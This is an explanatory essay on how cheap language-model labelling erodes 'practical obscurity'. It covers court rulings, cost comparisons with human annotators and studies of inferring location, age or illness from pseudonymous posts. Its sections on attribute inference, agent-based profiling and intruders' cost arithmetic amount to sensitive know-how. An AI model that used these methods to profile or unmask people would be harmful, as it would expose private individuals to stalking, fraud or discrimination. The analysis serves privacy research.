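# How cheap text labelling by language models makes large-scale privacy intrusion practical

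## How the cost of reading protected privacy

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text. It can read a passage and answer questions about it. Companies and researchers use these models to sort text in bulk, for example to find reviews that are complaints or emails that mention a contract. A model can also go through what someone has written over the years and note where they probably live, what work they do and whether they have been ill. Human readers could always do this, but they charge by the hour, and a model costs far less.

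In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman has posted on a public forum under a nickname for ten years, leaving 3,000 comments of about 60 words each. Anyone could open any of them. One mentions a tram line, another a night shift on a ward, and another the side effects of a drug. Reading all 180,000 words at 200 words a minute would take 15 hours. Nobody ever had a reason to pay for that, so she remained unknown for most purposes.

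Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, argue that the cost of reading no longer protects privacy. They write that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues that models find in pseudonymous posts, but that models find them more cheaply. If they are right, the privacy problem with language models is largely economic, and it affects people whom no investigator would have bothered to identify. Whether they are right depends on separate claims about prices, accuracy and motives, which are easy to confuse with one another.

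### Terms

Researchers have names for what a reader could do with the woman's comments. *Annotation*, or labelling, means reading a text and recording a fact or category about it, such as writing "topic: health" beside a comment. *Extraction* means pulling out personal facts that a text states outright, such as her age from "I turned 41 last week". *Attribute inference* means working out a fact that the text implies but does not state. If she complains about a tram line that runs in only one city, a reader can infer the city.

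*Profiling* means gathering scattered facts about one person into a single record, such as a page listing her city, age, job and illness. *Deanonymization* means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a named person, or to another account belonging to the same person. For example, a reader might conclude that a forum user is a particular nurse on a hospital's staff page, or that she also posts elsewhere under a second nickname.

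Companies charge for the use of a model by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A long word such as "unhappily" may count as two or three tokens, and the woman's 180,000 words would come to very roughly 240,000. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools such as web search over many steps to finish a task. An agent asked who wrote the comments might search, read some results, search again, and then either offer a name or give up.

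The last two terms measure how well such a system works. *Precision* is the share of its positive answers that are correct. If it marks 100 accounts as belonging to nurses and 90 of them do, its precision is 90%. *Recall* is the share of all true cases that it finds. If the forum has 300 nurses, finding 90 of them gives a recall of 30%. A stalker looking for one particular victim needs high recall, because otherwise the system may miss that person. A fraudster who will take any victim can tolerate low recall if most of the names the system returns are right.

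### Practical obscurity in two courts

*Practical obscurity* is the protection people have when facts about them are accessible but take too much work to find and combine. The phrase became established in American law through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), in which the justices borrowed it from the government's argument.

The FBI had compiled criminal histories, or "rap sheets", on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a journalists' organisation, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, requested the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Pennsylvania Crime Commission had identified the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts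 through a corrupt congressman. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only Charles Medico's rap sheet was in dispute, and the journalists wanted only the parts that were already matters of public record.

The journalists argued that Medico's interest in keeping the sheet private was close to zero, because the events on it had been public when they happened. No justice accepted that this settled the case. The majority saw "a vast difference" between the records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. They took the money the government had spent to prepare, index and maintain these files as evidence that the facts in them were not otherwise freely available, and reasoned that nobody would have needed the Act to get them if they had been.

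The ruling was narrow. A footnote limits it to the meaning of privacy under the Act, as distinct from whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy or claim a constitutional right. The ruling also concerned a compilation that already existed. It let the FBI withhold its summary but did not stop a private person from going from courthouse to courthouse to gather the same records. In 1989, the expense of doing so was the barrier.

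The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar problem 25 years later, this time involving a search engine rather than the FBI. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper had lawfully published notice of an auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. As the law firm Hunton recounts, he asked Spain's data protection authority to make Google remove links to the notice because the proceedings had ended years before. In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the court held that people can, under certain conditions, make a search engine remove results from searches for their name, even when the linked page is lawful. It reasoned that searching for a name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person's life, connecting information that would otherwise have been impossible or very difficult to connect.

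According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the right as a rule outweighs both the search company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page, but a person's role in public life can reverse this. The notice itself could stay online, but the remedy restored some of the effort needed to find it.

In both cases, the judges treated public facts as more sensitive when combined than when separate, and their rulings applied to whoever combined them. That works when the FBI or Google does the combining. If reading becomes cheap enough, anyone who can open the original pages can combine the facts, and a court will have no single clearinghouse to restrain.

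### Cost as a safeguard

The legal scholar Harry Surden turned the courts' intuition into a theory in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He argues that law, markets, social norms and "structure" all restrain behaviour by making some conduct more burdensome. Structure is his term for the physical and technical state of the world. Some structural constraints are deliberate, like a fence. Others are *latent*, meaning that nobody designed them and they exist only because something happens to be hard to do.

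Surden's main example is the paper court file. A typical case can generate hundreds or thousands of documents, some of them hundreds of pages long, with Social Security numbers and financial details scattered through them. To find one such detail, a person had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through them. No law prevented this, but hardly anyone did it on a large scale. Surden uses the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of a right, in which one person's right consists of other people's duty to refrain from something. If the effort required reliably makes other people refrain, he says, lawmakers should at least ask whether it functions as a right.

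While it lasts, such a safeguard can be stronger than law. A statute only deters, and a calculating offender weighs the benefit against the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught and convicted, whereas people rarely do something very expensive. But the protection depends on technology, and it can disappear quickly, without any public decision, when a new technology lowers the cost. Surden calls this a *rights-shift* and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law that nobody noticed they had.

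His court file also shows that the cost had several parts. Putting the records online removed the need to travel to the courthouse and deal with a clerk. Keyword search then removed much of the reading, but only for a snoop who knew which words to look for. A snoop could search for a surname, but someone still had to read the files to find every litigant whose testimony suggested a drinking problem.

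This distinction helps with a puzzle about timing. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, record that several scholars had already pronounced practical obscurity dead, killed by search engines. If so, language models arrived too late to do it any harm. Hartzog and Stutzman's own account suggests that a good deal was still alive. Information is obscure online, on their definition, when it lacks one or more of four things that people need in order to discover or understand it:

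- search visibility, meaning that a search engine can find it;
- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way;
- identification, meaning that something ties it to a person;
- clarity, meaning that an outsider can tell what it means.

They give the example of a Twitter account that shows only a first name and a blurry photograph. Anyone can find and open it, but few readers could say whose it is or follow its private references. They also cite the researcher danah boyd's work on teenagers who "hide in plain sight" by writing posts that friends read one way and parents another. Cheap reading by machines mainly affects identification and clarity, because those are problems of interpretation. A password blocks a model as effectively as it blocks a person. The forum user's 3,000 comments are easy to find through search and have no password, so she is protected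 only by her nickname and the tedium of reading her archive.

Lermen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why few pseudonymous accounts had been unmasked. Researchers had known for years that a few facts can identify a person, but an attacker needed either structured data or many hours of a skilled investigator's time to do it, and investigators reserved that time for high-value targets.

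The effort and expense of reading never stopped a determined searcher. In a 2013 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue that competent people with the right tools can always find what they are after, while less committed ones give up when the effort is great. Making reading cheaper and easier therefore changes little for someone under investigation by a well-funded enemy, but it matters to everyone whose only potential intruders were mildly curious or mildly greedy.

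Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the size of one such drop. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani calculated what different methods of tracking one person around the clock would cost. They priced an FBI agent at $50 an hour and added running costs and fees, but left out equipment.

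| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days | Times cheaper than five cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275.00 | $184,800 | 1 |
| Radio beeper, one car, two agents | $105.30 | $70,760 | 2.6 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $2,800 | 66 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 | 770 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $0.04 | $30 | 6,160 |

Labour explains nearly all of the cost differences in the table. Five agents account for $250 of the $275 that an hour of covert pursuit costs. A radio beeper still needs two agents on the road day and night, so it saves a little over half the cost of covert pursuit. The GPS device needs two agents for an hour to install it and an hour to remove it, which costs $200, plus a $40 subscription. Nobody has to follow the car in between.

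Bankston and Soltani draw a rule of thumb for judges from these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on government searches, should apply. Under this rule, using the GPS device violates that expectation and using the beeper does not, which matches how the Supreme Court had treated each. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but they defend it as easy to apply and better than asking judges to guess what the public expects.

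Applying the test to language models takes some care because the Fourth Amendment restrains governments, while much of the worry about cheap reading concerns companies, criminals and private individuals. Bankston and Soltani also confined their proposal to location tracking, though they hoped it would prove useful elsewhere. More importantly, they counted the cost of acquiring location data but expressly excluded the cost of reviewing it. That omission may be small for a month of one car's movements, but review is most of the cost when the data is ten years of someone's writing, which anyone can collect for almost nothing.

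In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2015) argue that reform of government surveillance should focus on deliberately adding friction and inefficiency, through legal means such as warrants or technical ones such as strong encryption.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that cheap labelling makes large-scale intrusion practical needs five things to be true.

1. The cost of labour kept intruders from examining most people.
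2. Language models label text for far less than people do.
3. What the models produce about personal facts is accurate enough to use.
4. Reading was the cost that mattered most, so cheaper reading makes mass operations feasible.
5. Some actors want to run such operations, and nothing stops them.

The first claim is about history, and the legal writers mostly infer it. Surden reasons from how tedious the work was. Bankston and Soltani supply prices, which don't show how many people the police would have followed if following had been free, though it is hard to believe the number would have stayed the same. The second and third claims can be tested by measurement, but what counts as "accurate enough" depends on the use. An advertiser loses little on a wrong guess, while an extortionist who writes to the wrong person wastes the effort and may draw attention.

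The fourth premise is the one most likely to fail, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that reading makes up a share *s* of the full cost of an intrusion, and that models make reading *k* times cheaper. The new cost, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*.

If reading becomes 100 times cheaper, which is roughly the saving that Robin Staab and colleagues reported for guessing personal attributes, an operation that spent half its budget on reading sees its total cost fall only by about half. To reach Bankston and Soltani's factor of ten, reading must have made up at least 91% of the cost. A large fall in the price of reading can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much an intruder must also spend on getting the text, checking the results and acting on them.

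The work of reading did not protect people from some kinds of harm. *Brokering Safety*, by Sharma, Kadri and Adler, is about victims of abuse, whose best hope of safety is often to be hard to find. Data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information, already let an abuser find a victim with one search and a few dollars. A language model adds little if he only wants her address, but it might help him work out which account is hers if she posts under a nickname, or learn what she has been telling people.

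The fifth premise is about how people behave, and low cost cannot establish it, since many harmful things are cheap but rare. It is connected to the first premise, though. If the expense limited intrusion to people with strong motives, then lowering it brings in people with weaker ones, and studies of intruders from the more expensive period will not have counted them.

### Was obscurity ever a right?

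A sceptic can accept all five premises and still see no wrong. The woman on the forum chose to post in public, and nobody promised her that the audience would be small or forgetful. The media-law scholar Jane Kirtley objected to *Reporters Committee* on similar grounds. She thought the Court had confused an expectation of privacy with an expectation that nobody would find out, and she argued that moving a public record from paper to a computer should not change its public nature. Heidi Reamer Anderson went further and called the right to obscurity mythical. She holds that losing some obscurity is a minor harm compared with the benefits of exposure, such as bringing police misconduct to light.

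The sceptic is mostly right about American law. The 1989 ruling interpreted one statute, and even Hartzog and Selinger (2026), who defend obscurity, write in *On the Right to Obscurity* that American lawmakers and judges have largely failed to protect it.

Surden replies that the absence of a law proves less than it seems to, because legislators rarely prohibit what hardly anyone can afford to do. They never passed a statute against reading every page in the courthouse, but this does not show that they considered the matter and decided to allow it. On this view, a law passed when the cost falls away continues a protection that people already had, and those who would let it lapse now have to explain why.

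The reply shows that people can have an interest in privacy even where no law protects it. It doesn't show that the interest deserves protection, since high costs have prevented good things as well as bad. For that, Hartzog and Selinger give reasons to value obscurity that hold whether or not anyone ever called it a right. They argue that people speak more freely when they don't have to fear that everything they say could be used against them, that they can join a protest without being entered in a government database, and that they can choose whom to confide in.

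Kirtley and Anderson still have a point. In 1989, practical obscurity defeated journalists who were investigating organised crime and a corrupt congressman. Surden accepts that cost blocks benign and even valuable searches along with harmful ones. He therefore advises lawmakers to identify and restrict the particular uses they object to, rather than make all searches expensive again.

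## What it costs to label text with people and with models

The second premise, that language models label text for far less than people do, is the easiest of the five to test, because the companies that sell access to models publish their prices. They charge one price for the tokens a customer sends to the model (the input) and a higher price for the tokens the model writes back (the output). The full cost of processing one text, its *unit cost*, also includes a share of the human work around the model:

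unit cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + *F*/*N* + *v* × *h*

*F* is the cost of setting up the job, mostly for the time someone spends writing and testing the instructions. *N* is the number of texts, so the set-up cost per text is *F*/*N*, which falls as the job grows. *v* is the share of labels that a person checks, and *h* is the cost of each check.

### One million short posts

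Suppose someone wants to know which of a million forum posts mention an illness. Each post has 60 words, like the woman's comments in the earlier example. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so each post is about 80 tokens. The instructions add 320 tokens to each post, and each answer takes 10. The whole job uses 400 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens.

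In October 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model. A job with 400 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens therefore costs $40 for input and $5 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 and $40 for a leading model, which brings the same job to $3,600. OpenAI charged the same prices for its own leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Prices for two other small models were in between, at $0.25 and $1.50 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $1 and $5 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

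A person who reads 200 words a minute needs 18 seconds to read a 60-word post. If deciding on and recording the answer takes another 12 seconds, one reader can label 120 posts an hour, and a million posts take 8,333 hours, or four years of full-time work. Prolific, a website where researchers and companies recruit people for paid online tasks, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour and charges companies a fee of about 43% on top, according to its page *What is your pricing?*. For employees, an older Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate puts the median wage of American data entry keyers at $18.17 an hour, before other employment costs.

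| Reader | Price | One million labels | Times cheaper than Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 in, $0.50 out | $45 | 3,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 in, $1.50 out | $115 | 1,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 in, $5 out | $450 | 320 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 in, $40 out | $3,600 | 40 |
| Prolific participants | $17.14 an hour with fee | $143,000 | 1 |
| Data entry keyers | $18.17 an hour | $151,000 | 0.9 |

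The 30 seconds per post is a guess, but people who worked twice as fast would still cost about 1,600 times as much as the cheapest model. The woman's 3,000 comments, labelled one at a time, would cost about 14 cents with Luna, $11 with Fable and $430 on Prolific. Anthropic and Google charge half price to customers who can wait for results.

The table leaves out the last two terms of the formula. If an analyst spends two days on the instructions, that costs about $540 at the average American wage of $69,770 a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). Having people on Prolific check 1,000 of the labels adds about $140. The Luna job then costs about $725, of which the model accounts for 6%. Human readers would also need instructions and checks, so the model is still far cheaper than they are. But further cuts in the model's price would save almost nothing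 on a job of this size. Reusing the same instructions on the next million posts would save money, so whoever processes the most text has the lowest unit costs.

### Comparisons with human readers

Cheap labels are of little use if they are inaccurate. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) ran what they believed was the first systematic comparison of ChatGPT's labels with those of crowd workers, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate what users post. The labellers had to decide whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, and what position it took on Section 230, a key US law on moderation. They also had to decide whether the text presented moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of 14 policy angles it took.

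Gilardi and colleagues had three trained political science students label text to provide reference answers. They then gave the same instructions to the model gpt-3.5-turbo and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They admitted only workers in the United States with good records. On average, the model matched the students' answers about 25 percentage points more often than the workers did. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the cost of a worker's label.

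The advantage was large, but the model still made many mistakes. When it had to label texts as relevant or irrelevant, it was right for 83% of tweets by members of Congress, 81% of news articles and 70% of the older tweets about moderation, but only 59% of a fresh sample of tweets from January 2023. Gilardi and colleagues explain that the model did poorly on tweets about the suspension of particular users because the instructions contained no example of that kind. Researchers use the term *prompt sensitivity* to mean that the wording of the instructions can change the labels a good deal. The only way to find out how much is to check the labels against human answers.

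The researchers also calculated accuracy only on texts where two students had given the same answer, which happened 79% of the time on average. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the texts that people found ambiguous, which may well include passing hints about where somebody lives. The model's consistency doesn't show that its labels are correct either, because it can make the same mistake twice. Two runs of the model produced the same label 91% of the time at its default setting and 97% when the researchers reduced the randomness, while pairs of crowd workers agreed 56% of the time.

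Petter Törnberg's 2023 study of political tweets compared GPT-4 with experts and crowd workers. They had to identify an American politician's party from the text of a tweet, so he could check their answers against the politicians' actual parties instead of other readers' opinions. GPT-4 did better than the human readers without seeing any solved examples, as *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) also notes. This task is closer to privacy intrusion than sorting by topic is, because party membership is a fact about the author. It is also an easy case, since politicians write to display their party and most people don't.

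Later results were more mixed. According to the same survey, Alizadeh and colleagues found that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, also beat Mechanical Turk workers and came close to ChatGPT. In *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) concluded that they sometimes are. Performance varied considerably even between simple yes-or-no tasks, and a much smaller program trained on human-labelled examples generally did better than ChatGPT. *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (2024) tested combining several labels for the same text, as users of crowd work often do, and found that adding good models' labels to the crowd's gave better results than the models achieved alone.

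The smaller trained program also matters to the economic argument because it was the main alternative to language models for bulk work. In 2020, the usual way to label millions of posts was to have people label a sample, train a program called a *classifier* to imitate them, and run it over the rest for very little money, rather than pay people to read every post. Gilardi and colleagues had drawn 2,382 tweets from a collection of 2.6 million for this purpose. Their thirtyfold ratio implies a price of roughly nine cents a label for crowd work, so two labels for each tweet in the sample would have cost about $430.

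For a single fixed question asked of millions of texts, language models therefore save much less than the table suggests. They save the most when the questions keep changing, because each new question used to require a new sample, new human labels and a new classifier, and now requires only a new sentence in the model's instructions. An intruder who wants to know whether somebody drinks, owes money, plans to leave a job or has fallen out with a sister would once have had to build four classifiers. The cost of human readers is the right comparison for this kind of open-ended curiosity, which practical obscurity used to frustrate.

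Researchers can no longer repeat the 2023 comparison with the same crowd. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026) states that the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* gives its last terms, under which Amazon charged a fee of at least one cent per assignment. At one post per assignment, the fees for the million posts would have come to at least $10,000, over 200 times Luna's entire bill, on top of the workers' pay. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports a 2023 finding that up to 46% of the workers were using AI to complete their tasks, so some of the work sold as human that year may have been done by machines.

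### Falling prices and longer tasks

The price of reaching a fixed level of performance is a more useful measure over time than list prices, since a newer model may be better as well as cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. Across the tests and performance levels Epoch examined, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

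*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) examines how criminals might use language models to find sensitive information in stolen files. It reports that GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, achieved higher precision than the original GPT-4 had at its launch in 2023, for a hundredth of the price.

Prices kept falling in 2026. The University of Florida's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page lists that model, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those rates, labelling the million posts would cost $460. On 30 July, three weeks after launch, OpenAI cut the prices to $0.20 and $1.20, which lowers the cost to $92. By October, GPT-6 Luna did the same job for $45. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition from cheaper Chinese models that companies can run themselves. OpenAI's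 *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says that analysing documents at large scale and sorting customer interactions could now become economical to run broadly. Sorting strangers' posts by illness is technically much like sorting customers' messages by complaint.

Prices can also rise, and some of the lowest are evidently temporary. Google Cloud scheduled a promotion for its Gemini 4 Argon model to end on 1 December 2026, which doubled the price to $4 and $20. Google has also announced that the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double from January 2027. These increases are still small compared with a gap of 40 or 3,200 times.

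The growing number of tokens that models use for each task is a greater threat to the low unit cost. Many recent models *reason*, which means they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Google's price list includes these "thinking tokens" in output, which costs more than input. If a model wrote 500 of them for every post, the cost of labelling a million posts would rise from $45 to $295 with Luna and from $3,600 to $23,600 with Fable. Human readers would then cost only six times as much as Fable, which falls short of the tenfold drop that Bankston and Soltani proposed as a test. A model hardly needs that much reasoning to spot an illness in a short post, but it might need it to guess someone's city from a tram line, a dialect word and a complaint about the weather.

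Agents use even more. An agent that searches the web must keep what it has found in view, so the provider bills the earlier pages again as input at each later step. If it opens *n* pages of *t* tokens each, one per step, the total input is

*t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so 20 pages contain about 50,000. An agent that opens them one at a time processes 525,000 tokens in total, because it processes the earlier pages again each time it opens a new one. On Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens, that costs $2.10. Providers offer a steep discount on text that the model has already processed, called *caching*, which lowers the cost to about 35 cents. Each search costs another cent, and the agent's own writing also costs extra.

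In a worked example from Anthropic, an hour-long programming session in which an agent takes in 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 70.5 cents. An hour of a person's time costs far more, but the same money would buy about 15,700 labels from Luna. If investigating a person took an agent as much work as that session, investigating a million people would cost $705,000, while labelling one post by each of them costs $45. The low prices that support the second premise are for reading text that has already been collected, and they do not apply to finding out who wrote it.

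### Errors that ruin a study and errors that don't

Labelling text with models can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested the statistical conclusions that social scientists draw from model labels. They repeated labelling tasks from published studies with many models and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. About one conclusion in three was wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with small models. They call the problem *LLM hacking* because a researcher can change the result, by accident or on purpose, by choosing a different model or rewording the instructions. The risk persisted with larger models and with very accurate labels.

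Accurate labels can still lead to false conclusions. Suppose two forums have 10,000 posts each, and 1,000 posts on each forum mention an illness. A model labels the first forum perfectly. Users of the second say "I'm dying" when they find something funny, and the model wrongly labels 300 of these jokes as mentions of illness. It has still labelled 97% of that forum correctly. But a researcher who compares the two forums finds illness in 10% of posts on one and 13% on the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Collecting more posts won't help, because the model will mislabel the new jokes too.

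Baumann and colleagues recommend paying for human labels. On average, 1,000 of them protected against false conclusions better than any method that relied on models. Researchers who must use a model should at least choose it by testing the candidates against human answers. At the rate calculated earlier, 1,000 labels from people on Prolific cost about $140. That is far less than the $143,000 for a million human labels, but three times what Luna charges for a million. The comparison of methods somewhat favours human labels, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human readers had disagreed and then treated the remaining labels as free of error. They acknowledge that real readers have biases.

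These problems need not matter much to an intruder. Someone who wants to sell a worthless cure to sick people would get 1,300 flagged posts from the second forum, of which 1,000 are actually about illness. The seller would waste 300 messages on the jokes that gave the researcher a false finding. He doesn't care what share of the forum is ill or whether he has missed anyone, and he can find out which labels were right by seeing who replies.

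Carlini and colleagues make the same argument about cybercrime. They describe the value of an attack as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. They argue that if 1% or 10% of the attempts fail because the model reported something that wasn't there, the attacker loses only about that share of the value. A criminal can therefore use a tool that fails too often for people who need every answer to be right.

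The argument assumes that failures are free, and sometimes they aren't. If a correct label earns the intruder *g* and a wrong one costs him *c*, acting on the labels pays whenever precision is higher than

*c*/(*g* + *c*).

An intruder who gains $10 from each correct label and loses ten cents on each wrong one needs only one correct label in a hundred to profit. If a mistake also costs $10, because it wastes an hour of work or leads to a police report, the intruder must be right more than half the time. Errors are therefore a much bigger obstacle for intruders who must invest in each victim than for those who send messages in bulk. They matter more when the intruder is looking for something rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real cases even if the model is accurate.

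The *c* in this formula includes only the intruder's own loss from a mistake. An employer who quietly rejects applicants because a model has labelled them heavy drinkers loses little when the label is wrong, provided there are other candidates, and the rejected applicant may never learn why. The employer therefore has little reason to pay for the checks that Baumann and colleagues recommend, and people who are wrongly labelled can suffer as much as those who are labelled correctly.

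## Inferring facts that people did not state

The third premise is that models produce personal facts accurate enough to use. This depends largely on attribute inference, because people like the woman on the forum don't state their city or income outright.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive test of how well language models infer personal facts from text. Their example is a comment, invented but modelled on real ones, by someone who always gets stuck at a nasty intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 named Melbourne, a city particularly associated with hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand side of the road.

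The researchers gave a model one person's comments and a fixed set of instructions, and asked for its three best guesses about each attribute. They did not train the model for this task. Earlier trained classifiers already worked fairly well for some attributes. In a 2018 competition to guess the sex of Twitter users from 100 tweets each, the best program was right 82% of the time after training on 3,000 labelled accounts. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time on a similar sample without any such training.

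### A test on 520 Reddit users

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues used 5,814 comments that 520 people had posted on Reddit between 2012 and early 2016. Two of the researchers read the comments and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes of each person, how certain they were, and how hard each answer had been to find. They could see which Reddit forum each comment came from, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases. The nine models received only the comments and their dates.

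The researchers scored the models on the 1,066 answers that the readers were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the readers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, matched on its first guess 51% of the time.

| Attribute | Profiles with a scored answer, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess correct |
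|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the easier attributes. Sex, location and relationship status make up 63% of the answers, and GPT-4's score would be 81% if every attribute counted equally. The income result comes from only 40 people, and GPT-4 put 25 of them in the correct income band out of five.

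GPT-4 came close to the human readers, and it had the advantage that it could draw on a little information about a great many places. The readers could find 51 of the answers only because they saw the name of the forum, such as one for Houston, but GPT-4 inferred many of these from the comments alone. Another of the study's invented comments comes from someone in Switzerland who had to do "RS" before university. The writer is probably male, because RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, but a reader unfamiliar with Switzerland would have to look that up.

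### What the 85.5% leaves out

The readers' answers were treated as correct, although the readers had never met these people. A second reader checked about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of the 246 answers that both were reasonably certain about. Only seven of the disagreements were serious. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on the 222 agreed answers, so some of its apparent mistakes were probably the readers' mistakes. But two careful readers can reach the same wrong conclusion, for instance about someone who has never lived in Seattle but writes as if they do.

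The 520 people were also easier to profile than most, because Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums that they considered likely to contain personal information, many of them devoted to a city or a state. Even so, the readers found a confident answer for only 26% of the 4,160 facts they looked for (eight per person). GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy was measured only on that 26%. The study did not count GPT-4's wrong guesses about the rest, so an intruder who acted on every guess could expect a smaller share to be correct.

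Some of the answers hardly required inference. The readers gave about a quarter of their answers the lowest difficulty score, which was for facts that people had more or less stated, such as having a master's degree or running a business. They gave only 8% one of the two highest scores. GPT-4 did not always need such plain statements, though, since it still got 55% of locations right after software removed the place names from the comments.

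The headline figure also lacks a comparison with blind guessing. If 70% of the people in the sample were men, a program that always answered "male" would identify sex correctly 70% of the time.

### Tests with independent answers

A better test needs correct answers that don't come from someone reading the same text. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) wrote profiles for 300 imaginary Reddit users, which supplied those answers, and had language models play the users in discussion threads. The models were told to stay in character but not to state the profile facts outright. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, has 7,823 comments. Forty volunteers who tried to tell these from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

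GPT-4 inferred 76% of the attributes correctly, about ten percentage points less than in the earlier study. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the absence of blunt disclosures. The invented people may still be easier to guess than real ones, because a model that plays a nurse and a model that tries to recognise one probably share stereotypes of nurses.

In SynthPAI, human readers' answers matched the invented profiles 83% of the time, and the researchers dropped the answers that didn't. If the readers of the real Reddit comments made mistakes at the same rate, GPT-4, which agreed with them 85.5% of the time, could have been right about the actual people anywhere from 69% to 98% of the time. The true figure would be near the bottom of that range if the same misleading clues fool both people and models.

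Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, checked inferences about real people against outside information. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four agents: one plans, one collects posts, one infers facts from ten posts at a time, and one resolves contradictions. They masked names and places in tweets by 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students, then compared AutoProfiler's results with these people's homepages and professional profiles. With GPT-4, 88% of the inferred facts about the privacy researchers and 90% of those about the students were correct. GPT-5 did slightly better. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts may not be typical, and academics tend to tweet about their work.

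The most convincing evidence about ordinary users comes from *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), which used 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users. These users had displayed their age and sex next to their usernames, so the correct answers came from the users themselves. The researchers removed comments that stated either fact directly. Staab and colleagues' simple method, in which a model reads all of a user's comments at once, was right 92.1% of the time with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The test covered only two attributes, and a guess close to the true age counted as correct. People who display their age may also write more openly. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the accuracy reported in 2023 came only from models agreeing with the researchers who labelled the data.

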